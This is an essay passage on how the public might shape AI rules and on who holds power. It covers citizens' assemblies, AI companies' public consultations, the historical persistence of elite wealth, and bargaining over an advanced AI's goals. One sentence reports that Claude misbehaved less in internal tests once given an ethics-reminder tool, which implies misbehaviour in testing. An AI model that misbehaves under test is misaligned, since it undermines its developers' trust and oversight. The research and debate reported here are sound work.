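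One reason for the difference between the two countries is legal. The Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so any recommendation to amend it that went forward had to go to the voters. Most of the French proposals needed ordinary laws, which gave ministers, legislators and lobbyists several chances to alter them. The Irish assemblies also answered one fairly simple question at a time, while the French convention proposed a whole programme, some of it expensive.

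In 2019 the parliament of East Belgium's German-speaking community, which has fewer than 80,000 people, set up a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 members who serve for 18 months. The council chooses topics and calls assemblies of 25 to 50 residents to discuss them. Members of parliament must then debate the recommendations with the residents and give reasons for any they reject. The council follows up on what the government does in response.

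This moves the choice of question from politicians to residents, although parliament keeps the final decision. Because parliament must give reasons, it also can't drop a recommendation without explanation. But the community decides matters such as schools and care for older people, which involve much less money and conflict than national climate policy, so its experience doesn't show how well the design would work in France. Paris has gone a little further with a permanent assembly that can draft a bill for the city council. The council adopted the first such bill, on homelessness, in 2024.

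### Anthropic's public constitution

AI companies began to borrow from these methods in 2023. That year Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to collect rules for a chatbot from the public. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that an AI system uses to judge possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, wrote and voted on their own principles.

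The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and off-topic or offensive statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other.

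Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200. If 90 percent of the large group and 40 percent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 80 percent support overall and a score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 75 percent of each group supports has less overall support but ranks higher, with a score of 0.56. This protects the minority, as the researchers intended, but one more vote from the small group raises the second statement's score four times as much as one more vote from the large group. Every participant had an equal ability to vote, as Huang and colleagues note, but not equal influence.

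The cutoff for the public constitution was a score of about 0.72, which required roughly 85 percent agreement in both groups, so the document excluded questions that divided people. The researchers chose this cutoff so that the document would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, 95. They also made other decisions that participants could not review. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's principles, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity because the model could not do this.

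They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did equally well in language and mathematics and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test, though raters scored it slightly lower for harmlessness. Its answers to political survey questions were a little less like those of every American political group, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often.

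This research had a small effect on Claude. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), Anthropic added one principle from it to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) restates the experiment's 50 percent overlap as 50 percent divergence, and argues that Anthropic showed democratic input would give different results and then ignored it. The arithmetic is right, but the other side would not necessarily reject a principle that appears in only one document. Many of the differences concern emphasis, such as whether a rule encourages good behaviour or forbids bad behaviour. His claim that the company ignored the input is better supported, because the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 does not mention the experiment.

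### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI announced its "democratic inputs to AI" programme in May 2023. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. It said in advance that the results would not be binding, at least for the time being. The teams built tools that, for example, supported video discussions or found statements that opposing groups could both accept. OpenAI reported on the projects in January 2024 and set up a small "collective alignment" team, but the grants did not directly change any rule for its models.

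For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

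That figure is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it appears. The model doing the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably brought its reading of the Spec closer to what people like. The participants also commented only on examples that OpenAI had picked, not on the Spec itself.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI explained that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. It also wrote that participants had judged each answer on its own, without weighing wider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. This is a reasonable objection to acting on the results directly, but a citizens' assembly would address it by giving members time and evidence to consider those risks. OpenAI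 acknowledged that its method needed more of both. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the proposals matched what they meant.

Meta's community forums are the company consultations most like an academic deliberative poll, because James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran them. At one forum in late 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. At another, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, in October 2023. They read briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. Most accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations or seem human, as long as users knew. In a later forum, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey gave their views on AI agents.

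Meta has said that results from such forums inform its work, but it does not seem to have linked a particular product change to them. The forums provide good evidence of what people think after discussion, though it is unknown how much Meta took their views into account.

### Google DeepMind's AI mediator

The previous section introduced the Habermas Machine as a possible remedy for unequal speaking time. Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind built it to test whether an AI could help people find common ground on public questions, such as whether Britain should lower its voting age. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five.

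A language model drafted statements from the members' written opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as ballots of equal weight and compared the drafts two at a time. If it predicted that three of the five members would prefer draft A to draft B, A beat B. After the members criticised the winning draft, the system repeated the ranking and vote. One of the participants, acting as a human mediator, wrote a statement for comparison.

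Members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no similar rise. The results were much the same in a sample of about 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs lotteries for assemblies, had recruited to match the population.

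The system gives equal weight to its predictions of what each person wants, so it treats people equally only if it predicts everyone's views about equally well. A person whose views are unusual, or who writes little, could lose influence without anyone deciding that they should. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56 percent doesn't show that the AI is better than a professional mediator. The experiment did not cover the rules for Google's own models, and it does not appear to have changed them.

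### Who writes the rules now

By 2026, company staff were writing the most detailed rules for AI behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as its lead authors, followed by three other people at Anthropic and "several Claude models". Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers thanked in the document are Catholic clergymen. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had sought comments from experts and expected to consult others in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

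Anthropic's later consultations have been wider, but it does not seem to have asked a representative sample of the public to write and vote on rules again. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its meetings in 2026 with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Scholars' discussion of how a mentor can act as an outside conscience led to an experiment. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved less in several internal tests. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. The sample was very large, but it included only Claude users who chose to answer.

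A bishop invited by an AI company may well give better advice on moral character than a resident picked at random, but the company chooses whom to invite. Scientific American discussed these meetings alongside Pope Leo XIV's argument that nobody should impose algorithmic power from above in an opaque and one-sided way, and concluded that the principle may be hard to put into practice.

At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from departments such as research, product, safety, policy and legal approves the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also reports that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. Meta also set its rules internally. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved a document that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic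 or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, whereas none of the public forums is known to have changed a rule.

The companies also decide how far their rules apply. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but Abiri notes that the company told *TIME* its models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits, its conditions came from a contract, so even a citizens' assembly that had written the whole constitution would have had no say over them.

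The companies' consultations follow the French pattern more closely than the East Belgian one. Participants count equally when they vote, rank or talk, but the organiser chooses the question and decides how to respond to the results. The French president had made a public promise that voters could hold him to. The companies made no such promise, and their users' main way to object is to stop using the chatbot. OpenAI came closest to East Belgium's duty to give reasons by explaining why it turned down some proposals. No company seems to have let participants set the agenda.

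### Advice, control and the case for each

Lazar and Pascal (2023) object in *AGI and Democracy* that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control." A company that accepts input has already decided where to accept it. Lazar and Pascal expect the public interest to conflict with investors' returns in many decisions, such as the choice of training data, and think that billions of dollars of investment will determine the outcomes whatever the company's legal structure.

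In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes tying federal contracts to public input. A council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to represent the country, would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train models on one of the three. They could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business.

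The council would choose from documents written by others, including AI companies and research organisations. The public could submit one too, but only with 100,000 signatures. As in the earlier example of the chair who offers five voters a single tax rate, if every option on the list suits the companies, a fair vote can't produce one that doesn't. Experts from government and industry would also compile the training material. Still, the council could amend the constitutions or replace them every two years, which is more than any company has offered the people it consulted.

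There are also reasons not to make an assembly's decisions binding. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if a small group chosen by lottery decides for everyone, the rest of the public has to defer blindly to people it did not elect and cannot remove. The 40 panel members in the city example may have reached a wise conclusion after months of study, but the other residents haven't done that study and may still disagree. An assembly that only advises has to persuade them. The Irish referendums are the best example, because the assemblies made recommendations and every voter then had an equal say.

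Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) also defend consultation in *Living constitutions*, as long as the organiser is honest about what it is. They are designing a constitution for nationally run AI models, with Denmark as their example, and borrow a scale that the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. The scale runs from staged participation, which exists only to justify decisions already made, through consultation to real control by citizens. They write that asking for input without a duty to act on it is "not thereby illegitimate", but that it serves a different purpose from a process with binding authority.

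Their proposal would preserve the disagreements that Anthropic's scoring method left out. Each provision would be classed as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Contested provisions would include a minority version with equal standing and a note of who had supported it and why. Outsiders could then see if the same community was always in the minority. In a computer simulation, the process stayed stable when half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith. But the simulation assumed that people with good intentions held three-quarters of the committee's seats, a strong assumption for a committee that a government or company would appoint.

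A published record can also help people outside the process who have no formal power. The French members could grade their government, and Reporterre could count the surviving proposals, because the convention had published all 149 of them. Abiri could compare Claude's constitution with what a sample of Americans had asked for because Anthropic had published the public version. OpenAI released its participants' responses as a dataset, so other researchers can check whether its amendments match them.

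This kind of pressure works only if someone keeps watch, the organiser cares about its reputation, and there is a stable text to compare with. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic for a modest commitment of this sort. He wants it to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on every change to the constitution, and to say publicly when it overrides either of them. That would give a say to an employee and a model, but not to Claude's users.

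## How long wealth and power have lasted in the past

The claim that AGI would make the distribution of power permanent assumes that power used to change hands. We can test that assumption against historical records, though they cover wealth better than power because tax officials and census takers wrote down what people owned. Inequality and turnover among the rich need separate evidence, since the gap between rich and poor can narrow while the same families stay on top, and new families can rise without the gap narrowing.

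### Florence over six centuries

In 1427, Florence was short of money after long wars with Milan, so its government surveyed what every household owned. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared this survey with the city's tax records for 2011. They linked people by surname because nobody has family trees for a whole city over six centuries. Italy has an unusually large number of surnames, and the ones in the study were on average nearly six times as common in Florence as in Italy overall.

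"Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run: Florence 1427–2011" estimates that the elasticity of today's earnings with respect to ancestors' earnings is about 0.04. If one family earned ten times as much as another in 1427, its descendants now earn about 10 percent more on average. Descendants of people at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5 percent more today than descendants of people at the 10th. For property wealth, the equivalent gap is about 12 percent.

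These effects are small, but they have lasted far longer than modern mobility would suggest. In Florence today, the elasticity between parents and children is about 0.46. If each generation passed on only that share of its advantage, the elasticity would fall to 0.04 after about four generations (0.46⁴ ≈ 0.045), not twenty. Barone and Mocetti think that mobility was much lower before industrialisation, and that grandparents and more distant relatives may also matter.

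A shared surname doesn't prove descent. Someone whose ancestors moved to Florence in 1900 may have the same name as a banker of 1427, which would make persistence look weaker than it was. When Barone and Mocetti randomly reassigned the surnames a million times, fewer than 1 percent of the results were as strong as the real one, so the surnames are informative. Survivorship is a harder problem, because fewer than half of the 1,900 surnames in the 1427 survey could be matched, and the matched families had earned more on average. If the families that left or died out had passed on no advantage, the elasticity would be about 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth. The 2011 wealth figures are also estimates based on income from property, so they miss most of what a very rich person would own today.

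Political power in Florence had a clearer end. The Medici, one of the city's banking families in 1427, went on to rule it, with interruptions, until 1737, when the last Medici grand duke died without an heir and the state passed to another dynasty.

### Elites that lost their property

China, unlike Florence, had a revolution that overturned its whole social order. The Communist land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s took more than 40 percent of the country's farmland from its owners, and the Cultural Revolution later closed universities and persecuted the children of landlords. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), the economist Alberto Alesina and his colleagues used household surveys that recorded the class label officials had given each family. They found that the revolutions had largely removed the old elite's advantage in the next generation. But the grandchildren of landlords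 and rich peasants earned about 16 percent more than others of their generation and had about 11 percent more years of schooling.

The evidence is limited to families that stayed in China and survived. Many landlords were killed in the land reform, and some of the richest families fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong. Alesina and his colleagues suggest that families passed on skills, values and ties to useful relatives, none of which the state could confiscate. The families did not pass on their old political power, because the Communist Party has ruled China ever since.

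Emancipation took away American slaveholders' main asset. Enslaved people had made up about half of the South's wealth in 1860. By 1870, the wealth of white southern households had fallen by 38 percent at the median and 75 percent at the 90th percentile. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) linked about 200,000 household heads from the 1860 census to the 1870 census, and 350,000 sons to the 1900 census. They compared families that were equally rich in 1860 but had surnames more or less typical of slaveholders in their county, and estimated that slaveholders had 38 percent less wealth in 1870 than equally rich people who had owned no slaves. By 1900, however, the slaveholders' sons had caught up with the sons of those non-slaveholders.

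In an article about the study, Ager and colleagues discuss places where planters also lost land or buildings, such as the path of General Sherman's army through Georgia and the Carolinas. Wealthy households there lost up to 40 percent more than similar ones in neighbouring counties, but their sons recovered too.

The researchers think that connections between elite families helped most, because slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less. This evidence is indirect, though, because they had to infer each wife's family from her first name, age and state of birth.

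The recovery is also less certain than it sounds. The researchers could match only about one person in five between censuses. The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so they gave each son the typical 1870 wealth for his occupation and area. A planter's son who farmed at a loss would look the same as one who prospered. In the published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) conclude that the sons "almost entirely" recovered and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940, whereas in the 2019 version the grandsons had overtaken their peers.

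The comparison is also with other rich white southerners, who had lost a great deal themselves. Compared with equally rich northerners, about a quarter of the fathers' losses persisted in the sons' wealth in 1900. So the old elite kept its position within the South while the South fell behind the rest of the country.

### Wars, taxes and levelling

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed one of four kinds of violent disaster: wars that mobilised whole populations, revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. After the Black Death, for example, workers were so scarce that wages rose and land lost value. If he is right, peaceful politics has rarely reduced inequality by much.

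Progressive taxation, which seems to be an obvious exception, may be partly a result of war. The top rate of American income tax was 7 percent in 1913 and 77 percent in 1918. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich mainly when they had sent much of the population to fight. They argue that ordinary soldiers' sacrifice made it seem fair for the wealthy to pay more. Extending the vote did not have the same effect by itself, which is further evidence against the simple prediction that poor majorities will tax the rich.

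Sweden is a problem for Scheidel, because it stayed out of both world wars. The richest 1 percent of Swedes owned more than half of the country's private wealth early in the twentieth century and roughly a fifth by the 1970s. Scheidel replies that Sweden also mobilised and raised taxes during the wars. The economist Daniel Waldenström, in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), thinks that most of the fall in Sweden and other Western countries came from ordinary people buying homes and building up pensions, and that wars and taxes on capital mattered less than Scheidel and others suppose. This makes it doubtful that levelling requires violence, though inequality did fall sharply during the wars.

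Ager and colleagues partly accept Scheidel's view, but their study shows that wealth gaps can narrow without much turnover at the top. A southern white household at the 90th percentile had 14 times as much wealth as one at the median in 1860, and 10 times as much in 1870. War had narrowed the gap, but many of the same families were still at the top a generation later.

### The break-up of industrial fortunes

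The industrial fortunes of the United States show the reverse, with wide gaps between rich and poor but many new names among the rich. In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld an order to divide John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil into 34 companies. The order reduced his control over the oil trade, but he became richer because he held shares in all the new companies and those shares rose in price.

Families have often done more damage to fortunes than courts have. If an heir and each of his descendants has three children, the fourth generation has 81 members, and $100 million that keeps its value comes to about $1.2 million each. Marrying other rich people can slow this division, as it may have done for the slaveholders. Cornelius Vanderbilt left about $100 million in 1877, and his eldest son doubled it. According to *Fortune's Children* (1989), by his descendant Arthur Vanderbilt, 120 members of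 the family met in 1973 and none was a millionaire.

A less anecdotal test is *Forbes* magazine's list of the 400 richest Americans. The investment researchers Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found that only 34 of the people on the first list, from 1982, were still on it in 2014. But the minimum fortune for the list rose from $75 million to $1.55 billion over those years, so someone who started at the bottom needed growth of almost 10 percent a year, after taxes, spending and gifts, to stay on. Most of those who dropped out were still very rich, and they or their heirs could still fund campaigns. The list is therefore good evidence that staying among the very richest for long takes exceptional returns, but not that old fortunes lose their political influence.

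### Equal votes on paper in the American South

After the Civil War, Congress and the army forced the southern states to let black men vote, and from 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. In 1876, about three-quarters of eligible black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina. Black politicians had a majority in South Carolina's legislature until that year (Naidu 2012, *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*). Republican officials taxed property to build the region's first public school systems.

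These gains depended on outside force. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) uses the location of federal troops and offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency for former slaves, to measure how firmly the government enforced civil rights. Black people advanced further where enforcement was firmer, and the effects lasted at least until the early twentieth century. The gains probably came through political power, which led to higher local property taxes and then to more schooling. They were smaller in the cotton plantation areas, where landowners had the most to lose.

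White Democrats took back the state governments in the 1870s, partly through violence and fraud, and then used the governments to control elections. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2024) describe some of the methods in a draft study, *Disenfranchisement*. Officials moved polling places at the last minute and told only white voters. Mississippi drew a congressional district 300 miles long and 20 miles wide to pack most of its black areas together. Some states required voters to put separate ballots into as many as eight boxes, and one ballot in the wrong box could cancel all of a person's votes. These rules were meant to waste the votes of people who couldn't read, an effect that Brazil's paper ballots had unintentionally.

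Poll taxes and literacy tests mostly came later, between about 1890 and 1910. Since the Fifteenth Amendment forbade any mention of race, the laws referred to money and reading instead. Jones and colleagues compared turnout in ten southern states from 1876 to 1912 and found that, in counties with many black residents, it fell more before these laws than after them. There are almost no records of turnout by race, so this conclusion depends on differences between counties.

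Informal power reduced black voting first, and the law then made that reduction much harder to reverse. Poll taxes and literacy tests usually required changes to state constitutions, and Democrats could not have won the votes for these while large numbers of black men were still voting. Once the changes had passed, undoing them took a supermajority or a new constitutional convention.

Naidu estimated the laws' effects by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where only one state had adopted a law. Poll taxes and literacy tests each reduced turnout by 8 to 22 percent. The number of teachers per child in black schools fell by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools. Farmland became about 3.5 percent more valuable, even though the black population, which supplied much of the labour, fell by 4 percent. Buyers pay more for land they expect to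 be more profitable, so this suggests that landowners gained. Using a model of the local economy, Naidu estimated that black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income, while landowners gained 12 percent. These last two estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but the school results do not. The school results are roughly the reverse of what Cascio and Washington found after literacy tests ended.

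Poor white people gained little, and many of them stopped voting too. The South had become a captured democracy in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, and the winners had chosen its electorate. This system lasted until the civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, credits the Act with economic gains for both white and black southerners.

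### What limited persistence

Death was the most dependable limit on how long a person or family held power. A family could also run out of heirs, as the Medici did. Organisations have no natural lifespan, which helps explain why a party or a church can outlast any family that leads it. But they too have had to hand power to new people, who may change course.

Heirs often had aims of their own. Rockefeller's descendants set up a charity, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which announced in 2014 that it would sell its investments in fossil fuels. His oil money had lasted a century, but the people in charge of it no longer shared his aims.

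The powerful also depended on other people's work. After emancipation, planters tried to keep workers in supervised gangs, as under slavery. Freed people refused to sign the contracts and moved to find better ones, and many planters had to divide their land among sharecroppers, tenants who paid with part of the crop. Planters got laws passed to stop employers from luring workers away, but workers still moved. The ability to leave gave black southerners some protection even after they lost the vote, but it did not protect their schools.

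The threat of revolt limited elites only when the people below them could organise and match their force. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolt. China's landlords lost their land to an armed movement with millions of peasant supporters. In the American South, armed white groups were stronger than black voters once federal troops had left, so landowners had little reason to share power out of fear.

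The Union army ended slavery and Congress ended the literacy tests, changes that southern politics could not make. The people who ran the southern states opposed both. They controlled their own elections, police and courts, but they belonged to a larger country where other people could outvote them. A government with no stronger power above or beside it would not face that limit.

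## Whether people with power would agree to weight everyone equally in an AI's goals

Black southerners regained the vote because the federal government could overrule the states that had taken it away. If an AI became more powerful than any government, nothing outside it could correct its goals in the same way. Some writers therefore want to settle in advance whose wishes such an AI should serve, and the best-known proposal would count the wishes of everyone alive.

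### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help him should give him box B. The AI would reason this way about every living person, on moral as well as factual questions, and act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, says that nearly everyone would still want the AI not to turn them into paperclips but might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the paperclip outcome and leave the toppings to them.

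Everyone alive would count, including young children and members of uncontacted tribes, but the AI would not simply follow the majority. A strong preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 percent. In principle, this approach comes closer to equal influence than a ballot does because it considers how much people care. But the AI would need a scale for comparing the strength of different people's wishes.

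Thomas Cederborg shows in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that an AI can scale everyone's preferences by the same rule and still give one person far more influence than others. Suppose the AI scores every option for each person, stretches each person's scores until they all have the same variance (a measure of spread), and picks the option with the highest total. Bob likes exactly one option and thinks all the others equally bad. If there are a million options, his one high score has to be stretched so much that his favourite ends up about 1,000 points above the rest. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the difference is only 2 points. Bob can therefore outvote about 500 such people who dislike his choice. With 10²¹ options, he could outvote about 16 billion.

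### The argument from fairness

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers of such an AI are ordinary people who do not deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. To test this, he asks what he would tell al-Qaeda programmers who were building the AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would tell them to include the wishes of the whole world, not just of people who share their beliefs, so he thinks he should do the same. He would also let anyone advise him on whose wishes to include, but would delete the adviser's name from the advice.

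This is a good argument against giving the builders extra weight, but it only persuades builders who want to be fair. It also doesn't settle who counts as everyone. In the Arbital account, animals and the dead get no weight of their own, partly because they can't protest or withdraw their support. The AI would still protect animals if people would care about them after thinking it through. Uncontacted tribes can't withdraw their support either, but Yudkowsky includes them, mainly because ignoring powerless living people seems unfair.

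### An obvious place to settle

Yudkowsky's other argument appeals to self-interest. If several companies or governments could each build a very powerful AI, and each expected the others to give their AI their own values, they would all have a reason to race or fight. They would do better to agree on the AI's goals. A Schelling point is an option that people choose because it stands out, even if they can't discuss it. For example, two people who have to meet in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Yudkowsky thinks equal weight for everyone alive is a Schelling point. He also expects rivals to agree on a method more easily while nobody knows what the AI would conclude.

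A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that equal weight is the obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their current influence, and a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter argued that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weight would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* accepts that including everyone is a Schelling point but suggests that Nobel Prize winners may be another.

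The same disagreement came up in 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. *Moral Alignment*, a post there, argued that AI should serve all sentient beings, not only humans. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied in the comments that this confuses morality with game theory. He argued that the AI's goals should include the people whose cooperation its builders need, and that those who care about animals can use their own share to protect them.

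Another commenter objected that, by this reasoning, heads of state and AI company employees would get far more weight than other people, because their cooperation matters most. They expected a few powerful people, some of them representing countries, to improvise a deal, and thought equal weighting too unlikely to be worth discussing as a practical solution. They knew of no bargain that had weighted everyone in the world equally, and added that most democracies don't weight their own citizens equally. The American opinion data isn't enough to establish how equally policy weights citizens, but representation in the US Senate is clearly unequal, because every state has two seats whatever its population.

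Habryka answered that almost any reasonable division would be far better than a fight, so he would support whichever rule was easiest to agree on. People will want to check the AI's instructions, and simple instructions are easier to check. Another commenter thought that if vegans held out for animals, ancestor worshippers for the dead and others for future generations, nobody would agree on anything and the powerful would get their way. Habryka also pointed out that one person, one vote is already surprisingly close to how humanity governs itself.

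The founding of the United Nations in 1945 supports the sceptic, because the winners of the war accepted equal votes only where they gave up little power by doing so. They gave every country one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly advisory. But in the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise force, they gave a veto to five countries, including themselves.

### What bargainers would agree on

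In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out what two rational sides should agree on. The Nash solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, which are what each would get if the talks failed. If each extra unit is always worth the same to both sides, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains after subtracting both fallbacks.

Suppose ten people control the most advanced AI, ninety don't, and the two groups have 100 units of resources to divide. Without a deal, the ten could secure 40 units and the ninety could secure 10, and the conflict would waste the other 50. Splitting those 50 equally gives the ten 65 and the ninety 35. The product of the two groups' gains over having no deal is then 25 × 25 = 625, compared with 20 × 30 = 600 for a split of 60 to 40.

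| Situation | The ten | The ninety | Each of the ten | Each of the ninety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks of 40 and 10 | 65 | 35 | 6.5 | 0.39 |
| The ninety's fallback drops to 0 | 70 | 30 | 7 | 0.33 |
| A fight would probably ruin everything (fallbacks of 8 and 2) | 53 | 47 | 5.3 | 0.52 |
| All 100 people bargain separately | 45 | 55 | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| Equal weight | 10 | 90 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, each of the ten gets almost 17 times as much as each of the ninety. The ten would reject equal weight because it would give them 10 units, and they could get 40 without a deal. The second row shows what might happen if AI did all the work, so that the ninety could no longer strike or withhold taxes. The ten would then get 5 more units without giving anything in return, so they also have a reason to weaken the ninety before the talks begin.

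The third row tests Habryka's argument by assuming that a fight has an 80 percent chance of destroying everything, which cuts both fallbacks to a fifth. The ten would now prefer equal weight to a fight, but they would still prefer the Nash deal, which gives them 53 units. The danger of a fight explains why rivals would make a deal, but Habryka has to rely on the simplicity of the equal rule to explain why they would choose an equal one.

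In the fourth row, each of the ten has a fallback of 4 units, each of the ninety has a fallback of a ninth of a unit, and a deal requires everyone's agreement. The ninety do much better than they did as one group because each of them can now block the deal. In practice, the ten could probably make a deal with some of the ninety and leave out the rest.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that the result of bargaining depends heavily on who has power and on what would happen without an agreement. They write that timing also matters, because people who are already very rich may want extra resources for aims that are never satisfied.

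The example assumes that the ten always want more. If 45 units gave them everything they wanted, the Nash solution would leave 55 for the ninety. AI might make everyone so rich that most people's personal wishes were easy to meet, but someone who wants to fill the galaxy with their own idea of a good society would never have enough.

The model also leaves out people's sense of fairness, which can lead them to reject an insulting offer even when they lose something by doing so. It includes no way to make the ten keep their promise once the AI is running, which affects whether a deal would last. It also assumes that everyone knows who is ahead. If all 100 people had the same chance of ending up among the ten, their fallbacks would be identical and the Nash solution would give each of them one unit. An equal deal is therefore most plausible early on, before the leaders are known.

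Yudkowsky, however, does not recommend his proposal for the first very powerful AI, because it is too hard to get right. In the Arbital account, that first AI should do a limited task, and its builders should agree beforehand to aim for humanity's wishes afterwards. They would have to honour that agreement when they were at their most powerful.

### Votes for countries

A different approach starts from what powerful countries might accept. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, because its AI improves so fast that nobody can catch up. It tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democratic countries, each with fixed voting power, under a temporary agreement that they would renegotiate after some years.

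Each country's voting power would reflect its population at first and then stay fixed. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Adjusting votes as populations changed would let a country seize power by rapidly adding people, perhaps digital citizens or children raised by robots. But fixed votes can also become unequal per person. Suppose one country has 300 million people and 300 votes, and another has 100 million people and 100 votes. If the second grows to 900 million while the first stays the same size, each of its citizens will have a ninth as much voting power as a citizen of the first. Forethought acknowledges this problem.

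People outside the coalition would have no vote, but they would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought argues that a global democracy is unlikely because the United States would have to give up so much power, and that pushing for one might lead the United States to go ahead alone. Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people adds far more moral diversity than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. That may be right, but it does not answer the fairness argument, since the billions left out have the same claim to be heard as the people inside.

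### Trading instead of voting

People with different values may not need to agree on one set of goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want an improved version of ordinary life, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, the few who did care could pay the others to treat those minds well.

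Trade can make both sides better off than a vote would, but it starts from what each side already has. In the example above, the ninety would be trading with 30 or 35 units. Trade also achieves little when two groups want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. And it can turn into extortion, as when someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value. They also warn that a majority could vote to ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly.

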